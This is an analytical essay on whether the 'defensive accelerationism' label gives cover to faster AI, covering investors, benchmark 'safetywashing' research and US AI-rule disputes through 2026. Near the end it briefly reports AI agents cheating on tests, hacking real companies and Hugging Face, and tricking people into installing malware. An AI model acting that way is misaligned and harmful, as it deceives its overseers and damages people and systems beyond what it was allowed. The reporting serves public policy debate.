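The agreement may have an innocent cause. Buterin thanks people from both camps for their feedback, including Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, who have long warned that AI could cause extinction. Reviewers like these can remove anything that would needlessly annoy their own side without making an essay vaguer.

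The agreement was also narrower than it looked. Nielsen regards e/acc, d/acc, effective altruism and several similar outlooks as versions of "technocratic capitalism", and quotes the critic Neil Postman's remark that the real argument is between technology and everybody else. A legislator who took the praise as a sign of general consent would overlook most voters.

### Words that each side can read its own way

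Wiblin suggested to Buterin that a cynic might say people liked the essay because it "hasn't really chosen a side". Enthusiasts read that technology is generally good, worriers read that AI may be an exception, and neither group learns which consideration should decide policy. Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension. Many builders want to save the world as well as make money, so a theory of what is worth building can influence them without any change in the law. He thought he could achieve more that way than by arguing about whether AI should go faster or slower. His view of where he has influence is sensible, but it doesn't answer the cynic, because a company deciding when to train its next model has to choose between going faster and going slower.

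Accelerationists and people worried about AI could also both accept Buterin's estimate of the danger without changing their policies. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9%, and Wiblin considered a figure around 10% almost as inconvenient as a probability could be. Wiblin thought the benefits of speed would far outweigh a 0.1% risk, but that carrying on as now would be crazy if the risk were 50%.

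Wiblin and Buterin also had a more generous explanation, which was that the essay takes AI-enabled dictatorship as seriously as extinction, so readers who hate central control could oppose it without dismissing the risk of extinction. Wiblin hoped that most people accept both risks and disagree only about which is worse. If so, the two camps do agree on something, but how they rank the risks still affects policy. People who fear dictatorship most will probably oppose international control of computing power, which those more afraid of extinction may accept.

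A reader on an online forum about AI risk could not find one cohesive idea in an essay of about 10,000 words, so the reader asked others to summarise d/acc in a paragraph without looking at one another's summaries. This is a good way to find out how much people agree. If each side is reading its own meaning into d/acc, accelerationists would tend to leave out the restraint, and the two sides would disagree as soon as somebody proposed a specific limit. The 2025 essay proposes such a limit, a soft pause. An accelerationist who shared the first essay and attacked the second probably liked only part of what Buterin meant.

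The label has since become broad enough to make this easier. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, ended a one-day summit whose organisers listed longevity, neurotechnology and "decentralized ai" alongside biological defence and security for cryptocurrency. A longevity researcher and an AI developer could both feel welcome there without discussing whether anyone should train larger models.

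### Defending one version and acting on another

People call another pattern "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle where the lord used the open land of the bailey and withdrew to the motte, a fortified mound, when attackers came. A speaker acts on an attractive claim that is hard to defend, retreats to a modest claim under criticism, and returns to the attractive one once the critics have left. For d/acc, the attractive claim might be that anything which makes AI more capable protects people, and the modest claim might be that people should build vaccines and secure software first. An investor could give a journalist the modest claim and choose investments by the attractive one.

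To show that this is happening, a critic needs to find the same speaker making both claims, preferably switching between them when someone objects. It isn't enough that some supporters make the modest claim and others the loose one, because any large movement has that kind of variation. The supporters who described their focus as "OFFENSE" don't fit, because they were open about it. Buterin doesn't fit well either. He became more specific about restraining AI after critics pressed him, but he then repeated his preference for slower AI to Verdon on a16z crypto's podcast, where the loose version would have been welcome.

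Andreessen's manifesto was more extreme than the practices of the companies he is involved with. It lists "tech ethics" as an enemy, but Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) points out that his firm has a written code of ethics and that he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people to work on trust and safety. The article still describes a risk that his argument "could provide cover" for people who can't tell reasonable limits from obstructive ones. The manifesto came out about six weeks before Buterin's essay, so accelerationists who wanted a justification already had an extreme one. d/acc could still help them win over people who find the manifesto repellent, such as a legislator who worries about AI.

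### Credit for earlier caution

People with a reputation for caution can escape criticism when they later act hastily, even if everyone is sincere and agrees on what the words mean. For example, a founder might start a company to detect new diseases, later move it into training general-purpose models, and hear no complaint from friends who would have criticised a stranger for doing the same.

Some of that trust may be deserved. A company that has held back a profitable product has given people evidence about how it behaves, which merely adopting a label does not do. The label provides cover if it makes people react more mildly to the same decision, or if a company answers questions about a particular model by pointing to its defensive mission.

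Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same announcement of a larger model, describing the company as "defensive accelerationist" to only one group, and asking everyone whether the law should require outside testing. If the label reduced support for required testing, it would be giving cover. The label could instead increase support by reminding people that AI can be dangerous.

In the 2026 debate, Verdon still argued for e/acc under its own name, which is some evidence against the idea that d/acc serves as a disguise. If the moderate label were very useful to people who want faster AI, the best-known of them would probably have adopted it. But he may not need it, since he isn't trying to reassure anyone.

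### A label that might draw accelerationists towards caution

Both camps would also be likely to praise d/acc if it made accelerationists more careful. People who ignore warnings from outsiders may listen to someone who shares their hopes. In the same forum discussion, one reader argued that Buterin was better placed to resolve the conflict than Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone. The reader thought that accelerationists respect Buterin far more and that his account includes the future they dream about. When Andreessen shared the essay, he sent his followers an argument that AI could cause human extinction, which they would hardly have accepted from Yudkowsky.

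In the interview, Buterin also suggested that people excited about humanity becoming superintelligent should instead work on the brain-computer interfaces and human-guided tools he favours. His example of a human-guided tool was an AI image generator, which can take 20 rounds of corrections when the user wants something specific. An accelerationist engineer who leaves a frontier laboratory to build such a tool has stopped accelerating general AI, even if they still oppose every proposed restriction on it.

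Buterin thinks campaigners for delay also need to explain what a pause is for. People may object to whoever would enforce it, too. He invited listeners to imagine picking a major government at random and letting it take over the world. He thinks this kind of distrust extends beyond American libertarians and drives about half of geopolitics. A form of caution that doesn't depend on one central authority might therefore win over governments that would reject a world regulator.

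If the label were having this effect, accelerationists who adopted it would give up a project, accept a rule they used to oppose, or quote Buterin's restrictions to their own side. Sharing the essay is weak evidence of either this effect or cover.

The forum's readers disagreed about whether d/acc could unite the camps. One thought it was good to look for "a banner to unite all the peoples". Another answered that d/acc leaves out people who think that speeding up some technologies won't prevent disaster unless the world also slows or pauses others. The first reader then clarified that the attempt was worthwhile, not that it had succeeded. Someone else's reason for staying outside d/acc was that Buterin's encouraging examples, such as smog, acid rain and the ozone layer, are problems that people fixed after years of visible damage, while with superintelligence there may be only one try.

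The objection that d/acc leaves some people out was stronger in 2023, before Buterin proposed the soft pause. But he would use it only under certain conditions, so d/acc still excludes people who want to slow AI immediately. A shared label is risky for them because, if a legislator hears that both sides have settled on d/acc, anyone who wants a pause today looks like an extremist rejecting a compromise, even though they never agreed to it.

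### A measured parallel: "safety" benchmarks

Something similar has happened to the word "safety" in AI research, where researchers could measure it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests that score models) mostly measure capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, contributed the idea.

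Their main analysis covered 26 chat models. They put the models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then used a standard statistical method to find the combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

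| Benchmark | Property tested | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
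| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on the first four benchmarks in the table by training a larger model and truthfully report the gains as safety results, even though the larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons.

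One of their examples is especially close to d/acc. The bias benchmark BBQ has a set of ambiguous questions and, only for comparison, a set of clear ones. Scores on the clear questions mostly follow capability, with a correlation of 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. BBQ's creators had explained what the clear questions were for, but they couldn't control how others used them, just as Buterin can't control how others use the name d/acc.

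Ren and colleagues suggest several causes of safetywashing, including researchers describing their work as safety to win grants. Another is what they call "safety by association", where people count work as safety research because it came from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, much like giving credit for earlier caution. They also think companies report flattering scores for public relations, especially when regulators are watching. These explanations are plausible, but their correlations don't test them.

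Later research on newer models makes the relationship between safety and capability look less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that capability had little to do with how readily a model chose harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was also among the most prone to harmful choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and much less prone to them. *PropensityBench* measured capability with the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a benchmark for alignment.

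*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three different abilities. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. Its developer could truthfully advertise it as the safest of the 18 by citing only the first result.

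None of these studies can show that d/acc legitimises anything, because they compare models' scores and didn't measure whether anyone trusted a company more or dropped a rule because of those scores. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, so a high correlation doesn't make the improvement fake, but it would probably have come from ordinary progress anyway. The benchmarks do show that a respectable word can become attached to ordinary capability gains without anyone lying. This can happen even in a field where researchers can check published scores, and nobody has comparable scores for "defensive".

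Wang and colleagues also found that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 models on one benchmark's main measure, because just over half the records were unsafe. Similarly, if most d/acc projects are things like air filters, someone who called every project defensive might be right most of the time and still be unable to recognise the exceptions.

Their experience with small samples is a warning for both critics and defenders of d/acc. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety, which looked like a strong trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Judging d/acc by a handful of well-known investors could be just as misleading.

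## How investors have used the label

Entrepreneur First (EF) is the easiest investor to check because it used the label for a programme with published terms. In May 2024 its co-founder Matt Clifford announced that he would personally run a small def/acc group in London from September. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) defines def/acc as building technology that protects people from the biggest threats they face, from pandemics and cybercrime to nuclear war and powerful AI.

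### Entrepreneur First's terms and criteria

Most founders joined before they had a company. EF paid for 12 weeks in which they looked for co-founders and ideas. If EF used its option to invest $250,000, half of the money bought 8% of the company, which implies a value of about $1.56 million. The other half converted into shares later, on the best terms the company gave other early investors. EF then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money elsewhere.

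Clifford notes that all EF programmes work this way, so founders got no better terms for choosing a defensive product. They did get his personal advice and access to people such as Jason Matheny, who runs the think tank RAND, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clifford also accepted a few teams that were already building something.

He published questions that interested him instead of formal selection criteria. Some fit Buterin's fields closely, such as how to detect the next pandemic, or whether there could be "Community notes for everything". Another is what technologies would make a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well. Buterin would rather companies didn't build highly autonomous agents yet, but they are a premise of this question. Decentralisation, which is half of Buterin's programme, is not a requirement.

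Clifford writes that people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it ("blunt the spear") or by building better defences ("strengthen the shield"). He defines def/acc as the second approach, so it deliberately leaves out the half of Bostrom's principle that calls for slowing dangerous technologies. He doesn't argue against regulation. He had just advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute and was asking what he could add from the private sector. But he names nothing that the programme would refuse to fund, and he calls defensive technology "close to a free lunch". One of his examples is missile defence, which Nielsen uses to show how a defensive technology can make its owner more willing to strike first.

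Clifford's definition has since loosened. On his website, he describes the programme as one for founders whose companies "make a future with powerful AI go well". Moulange (2025) quotes him in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* as interpreting def/acc "very broadly", as building infrastructure "for the future where our values win". The head of a frontier AI company could describe its next model in those words. The wording also fits badly with Buterin's wish for technology that keeps people safe whoever is in charge.

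EF doesn't seem to have published a list of the programme's companies, so it is hard to say what became of them. Microsoft, the group's exclusive cloud partner, offered its start-ups up to $350,000 in computing credits and advertised the credits for training and fine-tuning AI models at scale. That suggests many of the founders were building with AI, but fine-tuning a model to recognise fraudulent emails, for example, doesn't make frontier AI more capable.

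EF also does not seem to have said publicly that it turned down a profitable AI company for not being defensive. This is weak evidence against EF, because investors rarely announce the deals they reject and most of these founders had no company when EF chose them.

### What else Entrepreneur First backs

Asymmetric Security may have come out of the programme, though Entrepreneur First (EF) doesn't say so. EF lists it as founded in 2025, and the def/acc group would have finished its 24 weeks that February. Clifford also invested in it personally, according to MEXC's *Asymmetric Security Launches with $4.2M to Shrink Cyber Forensic Costs by 10x*. The company investigates fraud and break-ins involving business email, and EF advertises its service at half the price other firms charge.

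A service that finds out how an intruder got in is about as purely defensive as a product can be, and it also sells. Startup Mag quotes Chad Byers of Susa Ventures, which led the $4.2 million investment, as calling the service "compelling in its own right" and a route into the wider market for corporate security. Companies will pay for this kind of defence because they lose money themselves when it fails.

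According to its job advertisement *Founding Engineer* (2026), Asymmetric Security is also building realistic training scenarios and tests to improve its own defensive abilities and those of frontier AI laboratories. This work is harder to classify as defensive, because a model that learns to reconstruct an attacker's route through a network may also get better at finding one. The training could still help defenders more, and SecurityWeek quotes co-founder Alexis Carlier as wanting to make AI "an overwhelming advantage for defenders". But the start-up is supplying the companies that build general AI, so whether its work is defensive depends partly on what they do with it.

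Other EF companies have nothing to do with def/acc. Clifford's website lists Olix, which designs light-based chips for training and running large AI models. Clera's *Entrepreneurs First*, a directory of EF's investments, records $532 million raised by Olix, more than half of the $949 million it records for all EF companies. If the chips work, they will speed up AI for both attackers and defenders. EF doesn't appear to have described Olix as defensive, and investors evidently funded it without that label.

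A casual reader could also easily confuse def/acc with military technology, because the word "defence" is used for both. In Entrepreneur First's *New funding for Hadean*, the firm's head of funds, Carl Bishop, suggests that Hadean could become Britain's first "defence unicorn", meaning a private military-technology company worth over $1 billion. Hadean's dual-use software is going into Palantir's systems for classified work. Clifford had specified that def/acc isn't only about military technology, and Buterin is hesitant about even military technology that looks defensive.

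By October 2025, EF had largely gone back to its ordinary business. TBPN Digest's *Entrepreneur First's Alice Bentinck on finding pre-idea founders and running demo day* (2025) describes an event where 20 companies pitched to investors. Jack Clark opened it by talking about existential risk, but the main theme was young founders applying AI to old industries. Most of those companies are probably harmless. The def/acc programme seems to have added to EF's investments without changing what else the firm would fund.

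### Gitcoin and the "defensive mask"

The label is used most loosely in cryptocurrency. Gitcoin, which funds public goods largely in the Ethereum community, has distributed over $60 million through quadratic funding. *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) sorts existing projects by whether they are physical or digital and whether they help people survive or thrive. Some of the entries are plainly protective, such as the encrypted messaging app Signal and a voting system that makes bribery difficult by preventing voters from proving how they voted.

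Other projects on the map need more explanation. Polymarket, where people bet on future events, is included on the grounds that betting odds can separate good information from noise. The map also includes Superfluid, Sablier and Drips, which pay people continuously instead of in lump sums and have no obvious defensive purpose. Owocki puts these under "thrive", the heading Buterin added in 2025, which lets him include nearly anything useful and decentralised. The qualifier therefore rules out very little here, but the projects it admits are mostly financial software, and none of them makes AI models more capable.

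The most candid example of choosing the label for its popularity also comes from Gitcoin. Mathilda DV.eth (2026), in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, proposed replacing the platform's general grants with a year of d/acc campaigns because d/acc is "the current meta" in the Ethereum community. "Meta" is gaming slang for whatever strategy is currently winning. Under the draft, Gitcoin would "get upside in the things that we fund" and measure how much money it can return to holders of its token. One commenter understood the plan to include $150,000 in matching money for the campaigns, compared with more than $1 million a year in running costs.

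Gitcoin presumably chose this theme for its grants because the label was fashionable, which is opportunism of a sort. But it is a poor example of cover for faster AI, because the sums are small and, under the draft, the money would go to neglected areas, with explicit criteria and payment by milestones.

Owocki (2026), a supporter of defensive accelerationism, complains in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that nobody has checked which projects live up to their defensive claims and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". He wants funders to ask what a project would do if it succeeded, as well as whether the product works and the business can last. A deepfake detector, for example, could help someone make better deepfakes, because they could keep adjusting their images until the detector accepted them. Owocki still considers detectors legitimately defensive and thinks one could become a multi-billion-dollar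 company.

He doesn't name any project that fails his test. He also proposes that one organisation should check projects, raise the money and coordinate the funders, and his description of it sounds a lot like Gitcoin. An organisation that gains from a larger d/acc movement would then decide what counts as defensive.

Moulange, who writes about AI and biosecurity, passes on two more specific questions from Matheny. How long would a rival power take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? And how long would a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s take? The answers could count against an applicant. Moulange thinks AI tools for designing new proteins don't favour defenders, because they help about equally with vaccines and with germs, in a field that already favours attackers. Tools for tracing an engineered germ back to the laboratory that made it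 do favour defenders, because they deter attackers and are of no use to them. An investor who applied this reasoning consistently would turn down some impressive biotechnology. Clifford listed Matheny as an adviser, so EF had access to the person who wrote the questions, but Clifford's announcement doesn't use them.

### Buterin's grants

Buterin's own spending stays close to his 2023 list. Owocki reports that Buterin's two funds, Balvi and Kanro, have distributed over $400 million for open biosecurity research, pandemic prevention and cleaner indoor air. Balvi gave the University of Maryland $9.4 million to research the use of ultraviolet light to kill germs indoors (Blake, *Funding Will Pave Way for Widespread Indoor Deployment of Germicidal UV Disinfection*). Balvi has also supported Varro, which makes sensors that detect germs in the air.

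Another grant went to PopVax, whose open-source Covid vaccine was heading for clinical trials in Australia in 2026. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reports that Buterin presented this as d/acc in practice, and that PopVax used AI to develop the vaccine. The use of AI gives accelerationists a fair point, since general AI progress may have helped PopVax make a purely protective product without having to build a frontier model itself.

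These are gifts, so nobody has to choose between protecting people and repaying investors. But they don't show that the label changed Buterin's behaviour. Balvi was paying for Covid research before Buterin coined the term, and he would probably have continued whatever he called the work.

The table sorts some of these products by whether they belong to one of Buterin's four fields and whether they make general AI more capable.

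| Product | Buterin's field | Makes general AI more capable? | Who has called it d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ-killing ultraviolet light | Biological | No | Buterin |
| PopVax's vaccine | Biological | No | Buterin |
| Continuous payments | None of the four | No | Owocki |
| Asymmetric's investigations | Cyber | No | Nobody known |
| Asymmetric's training scenarios | Cyber | Possibly | Nobody known |
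| Olix's chips | None of the four | Yes | Nobody known |

In these examples, people applied the label to products that don't advance general AI, and the investment that clearly does advance it did not carry the label. This counts against the claim that investors use d/acc to disguise faster AI. But the selection is small and uneven, and it leaves out most of the products of EF's def/acc group, which would be the best test.

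### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would be a more important example if it used the label. It has invested in developers of general-purpose AI, including Mistral and xAI, so it stands to gain if they grow quickly and face few restrictions. The firm's connections with d/acc include the debate with Verdon, Andreessen's sharing of Buterin's first essay, and partners' attendance at EF's October 2025 event.

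None of this amounts to adopting d/acc. Venture capitalists go to start-up events to find companies to invest in. The page where a16z republished the debate doesn't mention d/acc. It also lists Lazzarin's episode against an AI pause, with a notice that such posts express individuals' views, not the firm's. That notice is legal boilerplate, and a listener may reasonably doubt that the firm is neutral about a pause. But Lazzarin can oppose a pause without claiming to be a defensive accelerationist.

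There is no well-known case of a partner describing an investment in a general AI developer as d/acc, or of the firm advertising a d/acc fund. Either would be clear evidence that the firm had adopted the label.

### What investors can afford to fund

An investor who has to earn returns can't simply pick whatever protects the most people. Suppose a germ sensor would produce $10 billion of benefit, but the company selling it would be worth only 1% of that, or $100 million, because most of the benefit would go to people who never buy a sensor. A corporate security product would produce $1 billion of benefit, and its maker would be worth 20% of that, or $200 million. An investor who ended up with 8% of each company would have $8 million from the sensor and $16 million from the security product, so the security product would be the better investment even though it does a tenth as much good.

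Harm to strangers doesn't affect the investor's return either. If the second company sold a general AI model that caused $2 billion of damage to people who couldn't sue, the investor would still have $16 million. An investor could sincerely want to fund defensive companies, choose the most profitable ones that qualify, and gradually accept looser definitions of "defensive" because they include better investments.

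Moulange recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then more or less shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Owocki expects d/acc funding to split in a similar way, with venture capital paying for security software and deepfake detectors, and philanthropy for open standards and basic research. He thinks community energy and food projects will struggle to attract any venture money.

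Buterin sees another problem with the defences that do get private funding. He says the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary. He thinks this makes the public trust them less, and leads people to focus on winning an industry when they should be making sure the defences arrive in time.

Investors can fairly reply that they have paid for defences that might not otherwise exist. TechInformed reports that OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which plans to work out what biological threats AI makes possible and prepare medical countermeasures in advance. The investment didn't depend on the d/acc label. It is also a step towards having the developer of a risky technology pay for protection against it, although OpenAI didn't have to delay a model to invest.

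Paying customers also help to show whether a defence works. Moulange sharply criticises academic papers that promise to "accelerate vaccine development" with a new AI tool when nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need it or told them it exists. The software is often so badly documented that it takes a month to install. A company with such a product would soon lose its customers. He therefore wants more start-ups and fewer abandoned research projects. Where there is no market, he wants funders to run randomised trials of how much a tool helps defenders.

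This argument for private investment is strong for email security, where the victims are also the customers, but weaker for pandemics. In October 2025, Moulange wrote that many of his colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had yet to benefit from any defensive programme run by a major AI company. Some would have welcomed better access to existing models, which would have required the companies to vet users and build secure systems, but not to train new ones.

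## How the label and its arguments appear in fights over AI rules

The political half of the charge is that d/acc makes opposition to AI rules look responsible. If this happened often, opponents of particular rules would call themselves d/acc, or at least argue that society should build defences instead of restricting AI. American politics offers many cases to check, because companies, legislators and campaign groups have argued about AI rules almost constantly since early 2024.

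The label hardly appears in the best-known statements from these disputes, and the argument for defences instead of restrictions is nearly as rare.

| Dispute | People who have adopted the d/acc label | "Build defences instead", without the label | Main arguments against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Buterin, who defended the bill against some criticism | Nobody prominent | Harm to open-source AI, start-ups and California |
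| Federal pre-emption, 2025–26 | Nobody known | OpenAI's policy blueprint comes close | Fifty sets of state rules, slower innovation |
| The 2026 elections | Nobody known | Nobody prominent | Innovation, China, delayed benefits |
| Pacing frontier AI, 2026 | Buterin, who opposes racing ahead | Nobody prominent | China, and companies' freedom to slow down by themselves |

Lobbyists may use other words when they talk to officials in private, but a label can reassure voters only if somebody uses it in public.

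### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered a new model only if training it cost more than $100 million and took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. It covered an adapted model only if the adaptation cost more than $10 million and took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. From 2026 they would also have had to hire outside auditors.

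Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Critics said that it would make developers who published a model's weights responsible for what other people did with them, and that AI companies would leave California. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules. In August, Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and softened several of the bill's requirements. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

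No leading opponent of the bill seems to have campaigned in the name of d/acc, though one could have made a d/acc case against it. Open models give many people defensive tools, so a law that discourages developers from publishing them might weaken defence as well as concentrate power. Buterin was the obvious person to argue this, but he thought the bill would not affect most open models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Buterin made a similar complaint, that the bill was "overfitted", but he published it more than three months after the veto, so Newsom can't have used it as cover.

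The veto delayed regulation in California by about a year. Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. According to The Decoder, it introduced disclosure rules and whistleblower protections from 2026. Capitol Releases reports that New York passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, and that in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors. SB 1047 would have required them in California.

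### Federal pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption want Congress or the president to override state laws like these. NOTUS reports that two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one of them, a ten-year moratorium. In *Failing the Future*, a spring 2026 essay on AI politics, Leicht calls this "empty" pre-emption because it would have cancelled the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post about who will write the rules in 2027, that states run by both parties kept pursuing AI laws anyway.

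The usual case for pre-emption is that companies, especially small ones, struggle to obey fifty sets of rules. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. In The Decoder's account, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company had backed SB 53 because federal progress was slow, and that simple national standards could protect smaller firms. Clark thus accepted much of the case for national rules, but he and Sacks disagreed about what should apply until such rules exist.

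Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) argue in *Public Comment re*, a filing to the Federal Trade Commission from the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, that replacing many regulators with one solves nothing if the result still "burdens innovation and expression". They object to the burden of regulation, whoever imposes it, and their argument doesn't depend on anybody building defences.

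d/acc doesn't clearly favour either side of this dispute. Someone who wants to spread power, and who admires Swiss cantons as Buterin does, has a reason to let states make their own rules. But large companies can afford fifty legal teams and small ones can't, so a patchwork of laws might concentrate the industry. An empty moratorium is harder to defend on d/acc's terms, since it would also block states from adopting Buterin's own proposal to make companies liable for harm.

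The nearest personal link between d/acc and the White House is Sriram Krishnan. Buterin thanked him for feedback on the 2023 essay, and in December 2024 Trump named him senior White House policy adviser on AI, to work with Sacks. The thanks are weak evidence that Krishnan agreed with the essay. People often comment on drafts because they disagree with them, and Buterin thanks Nate Soares in the same sentence, so the same inference would make Soares a supporter too. The connection would matter if Krishnan had used d/acc to argue against a rule while in office, but there is no well-known case of that.

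By December 2026 the advocates of pre-emption had lost ground. Parekh writes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, although Trump would still have to sign it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules in most areas.

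### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Technology executives and investors fund it to support fast AI development and lighter regulation. Citation Needed, which tracks such spending, records a gift of $12.5 million from Marc Andreessen on 11 February 2026, and another from his business partner Ben Horowitz the same month.

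The committee's language is much closer to Andreessen's own manifesto than to d/acc, although he had shared Buterin's first essay approvingly. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the committee threatened at its launch in 2025 to run negative advertisements against candidates whose policies "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI, or delay AI's benefits. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it backs "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework. NOTUS calls "national framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. If so, the phrase already makes opposition to existing rules sound like support for better ones, which is what critics suspect d/acc of doing.

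Leading the Future's best-known target was Bores, who ran for Congress in New York and lost his primary in June 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the committee had by then raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races. Citation Needed gives a lower total of $80.8 million for the committee and two affiliates, perhaps because Axios included pledges.

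It is unclear how much the money achieved. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, one lost, and two hadn't yet faced voters. Every candidate backed by its main opponent, Public First Action, also won, except Bores. Since both groups won nearly all their decided races, they probably backed many candidates who would have won anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in June that "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million, and judged that AI companies had got very little in return. Leading the Future still had $31 million for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

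This spending shows a well-funded campaign against strict AI rules, but the campaign did not need a defensive label. Its backers wanted politicians to fear it and do not seem to have been trying to look cautious. A reputation for moderation might have got in their way.

One affiliate, Build American AI, might have more reason to want a gentler name. It runs issue campaigns, organises supporters against stricter regulation, and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed says the group presents the industry's agenda as having broad public support, which is a different kind of cover from a gentler name.

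### Pacing the frontier

Since August 2026, the largest dispute has been over whether to slow the most advanced AI, or "pace the frontier". It began with an open letter that called for preparations in case a slowdown became necessary. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Investigators then found that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

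The legislators behind the state laws joined in on 3 September. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. According to Capitol Releases, they wanted the companies to act immediately under an agreement that third parties would verify, while governments worked on laws.

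Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown about a week later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk appeared to agree with him. Trump rejected the idea because of the race with China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that the country could have guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. In these remarks, he did not argue that faster AI would protect Americans from hackers or disease.

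In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out what a law should contain. Parekh describes five parts:

- A speed limit on using AI to build the next AI.
- Risk assessments that also cover models a company uses only internally.
- Government testing, or testing by licensed outsiders, with the power to block a training run.
- Evaluators who work inside AI companies much as bank examiners work inside banks.
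- Capability thresholds, so that an agency could block a model that became too capable without matching safeguards.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Anthropic also took some steps by itself. One is a 14-day version of the speed limit.

The thresholds are very close to what "differential" ought to mean. They hold back a dangerous capability until protection catches up, then let the developer proceed. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal the same day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman didn't name an enforcer. Still, two companies that don't call themselves d/acc proposed restraints that many projects with the label would never have to consider.

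Buterin's soft pause would limit computing power instead. Amodei suggested a computing limit in September, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Thresholds also require someone to judge which models are safe enough, and a government could be lenient with its own army's supplier. The soft pause allows no such exceptions, but it would stop safe models along with dangerous ones.

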